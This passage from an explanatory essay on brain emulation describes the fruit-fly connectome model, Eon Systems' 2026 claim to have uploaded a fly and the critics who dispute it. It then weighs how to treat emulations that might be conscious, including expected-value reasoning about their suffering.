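Preserving consciousness and preserving identity require copying different details of the brain. The bird-like cortex might be conscious but lose everything stored in Ruth's cortical connections, unless someone found a way to translate her memories into the new circuits. The input-output module would report her childhood memories perfectly, but it is the least likely of the three to share her experience. If an emulation convinces Ruth's family, that is therefore better evidence that it has kept her memories than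 that it has kept her consciousness.

### The simulated fruit fly

Researchers have already tried to bring a simulated brain to life in a simulated body. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million connections. In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model. They used a very simple neuron called leaky integrate-and-fire. Its voltage, V, rises or falls with the signals it receives and otherwise leaks back towards a resting value:

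τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + input

Here τ sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The strength of each connection depends on how many synapses join the two neurons. The model treats the connection as excitatory or inhibitory based on which neurotransmitter researchers think the first neuron releases.

Although it was built from little more than a wiring map, the model predicted which neurons respond when a fly tastes sugar and identified pathways for feeding and grooming. It reaches only part of level 4, because its synapses don't change with experience.

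#### What Eon Systems claimed

Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, connected this model to an existing simulation of a fly's body. In March 2026 its chief executive called the result "a real uploaded animal" (Andregg 2026, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*). He reported 91% "behavior accuracy" but did not explain how Eon had measured it. He also said that the simulated fly couldn't form long-term memories.

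Two days later the company published a more cautious technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The system works in a loop:

1. Something happens in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, and activates the matching sensory neurons in the brain model.
2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The program reads the activity of a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body. It translates this into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
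4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

The body's walking controllers had already been trained to imitate real flies, so the brain model didn't have to coordinate the six legs. Flies have more than 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon used only a handful, and its engineers set by hand how strongly these affected movement. A second model produced visual activity for the brain, which Eon called "decorative" because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did. Hunger, arousal, hormones and learning were largely missing.

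#### What the critics said

In a fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands from the brain into leg movements. Zeleznikow-Johnston's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that Eon simulated none of them. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* maps a fly's brain and nerve cord together, and its abstract reports that the neurons controlling a body part respond mainly to sensory neurons in the same part, through local feedback loops. This suggests that a simulation without the nerve cord leaves out much of the circuitry that controls the fly's body.

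Zeleznikow-Johnston argues that the video would have looked much the same if the whole brain model had been replaced by a short script that made the fly groom if there was dust, feed if there was sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The Carboncopies Foundation, where Linssen and Koene work, makes a similar objection in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It says that the body model can hide a brain model's mistakes, and that validating an emulation means comparing its internal activity with a living fly's.

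In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington attached a model of the *C. elegans* nervous system to a virtual fly body and trained another network to translate between them, and the fly walked. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga thinks a random network connected to the body in this way might do as well, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

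The experiment shows that fly-like walking is poor evidence of a fly-like brain, at least when another network has learned to control the legs. It doesn't show that the connectome in Eon's system contributed nothing. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from reward, to join its parts. But Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand, so the two systems may differ in important ways. A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* also noted that worms crawl rhythmically, so their circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm for walking. Replacing each connectome with a shuffled version would show how much the wiring added.

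Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter it was fair to say this was not a full copy of a fly. Kenneth Hayworth, who advised Eon privately, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*

#### Whether the missing detail matters

Readers of Zeleznikow-Johnston's essay disagreed about how much an emulation can get wrong. One commenter suggested that single neurons matter less in large brains, so an emulation that copied the wiring but used simple model neurons might work fairly well. Another replied that brains may tolerate many small, random errors but not the loss of a whole signalling pathway, which would distort activity everywhere in the same direction. A tiny amount of LSD, for example, can transform a person's experience. Omitting neuromodulators would cause this kind of systematic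 error.

Eon's simulated fly had the wiring of the brain regions that Klein and Barron identify with the phenomenal interface, but it had almost no changing needs to compare and couldn't learn what was good or bad. So even if real flies are conscious in the way Klein and Barron propose, the simulation lacked much of what their theory requires.

According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, within two years. Most people are more confident that mice feel pain than that flies do, so a convincing emulation of a mouse would make it much harder to put off deciding how to treat emulations.

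### How to treat an emulation that might be conscious

Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, but that Eon takes the possibility seriously and wants to give the fly a rich environment. It is unclear how a richer environment would help a fly that can't learn. Still, the general worry is reasonable. Sandberg has proposed a principle of assuming the most, under which we should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Experiments too cruel to do on a living mouse would then also be too cruel to do on an emulated one.

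The argument for the rule is that hurting a program that feels pain is a worse mistake than being kind to one that feels nothing. Needless kindness wastes some effort, but because software is easy to copy, we may inflict the pain thousands of times.

The rule ignores how likely the emulation is to be conscious. Suppose we put the chance at 10% for an emulated mouse, and a laboratory wants to run 1,000 copies through a painful experiment. The expected number of mice in pain is 100, but under the rule we would count 1,000. This makes no difference when a precaution is easy, such as switching off the simulated pain pathways, since even 100 mice would justify it. It makes a large difference when a precaution requires a lot of resources. Keeping every copy running indefinitely, because deleting one might be killing, would use resources that could help animals and people who are certainly or almost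 certainly conscious.

The rule also needs a limit on what counts as an emulation. Shiu's original model has no body and does nothing unless someone stimulates it, but it contains nearly every neuron in the fly's brain. If it counts, so might many ordinary models in neuroscience. Under a sensible version of the rule, we would be more cautious the more a model copies the functions that plausible theories connect with consciousness, and the more confident we are that the original animal is conscious.

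Assuming that an emulation can feel whatever the original could may not be cautious enough if the emulation is faulty. Linssen and Koene warn that cheap, low-fidelity emulations could suffer from mental disorders that don't exist in nature. An emulated person with badly calibrated neuromodulators might be in constant terror, although the original never was. The original's experience is a guide to what a good copy would feel, but a bad copy could suffer more. This risk is a reason to test parts of the emulated brain separately, and to stop a run when activity in its pain or fear circuits goes far outside the normal range.

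Linssen and Koene also consider that an emulated person might ask the company running her to stop the program and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. A hacker could break into her data centre and torture her until her family paid a ransom. If she is a person, she would need legal protection against both the hacker and a company that refused her request.

Someone deciding whether to become an emulation should be cautious in the opposite direction. If the scan destroys Ruth's brain and the emulation feels nothing, her experience ends, even if the program goes on talking to her family. Before the scan, it is therefore safer for her to assume that the emulation might not be conscious, although once it is running and asking not to be switched off, it is safer for everyone else to assume that it might be.
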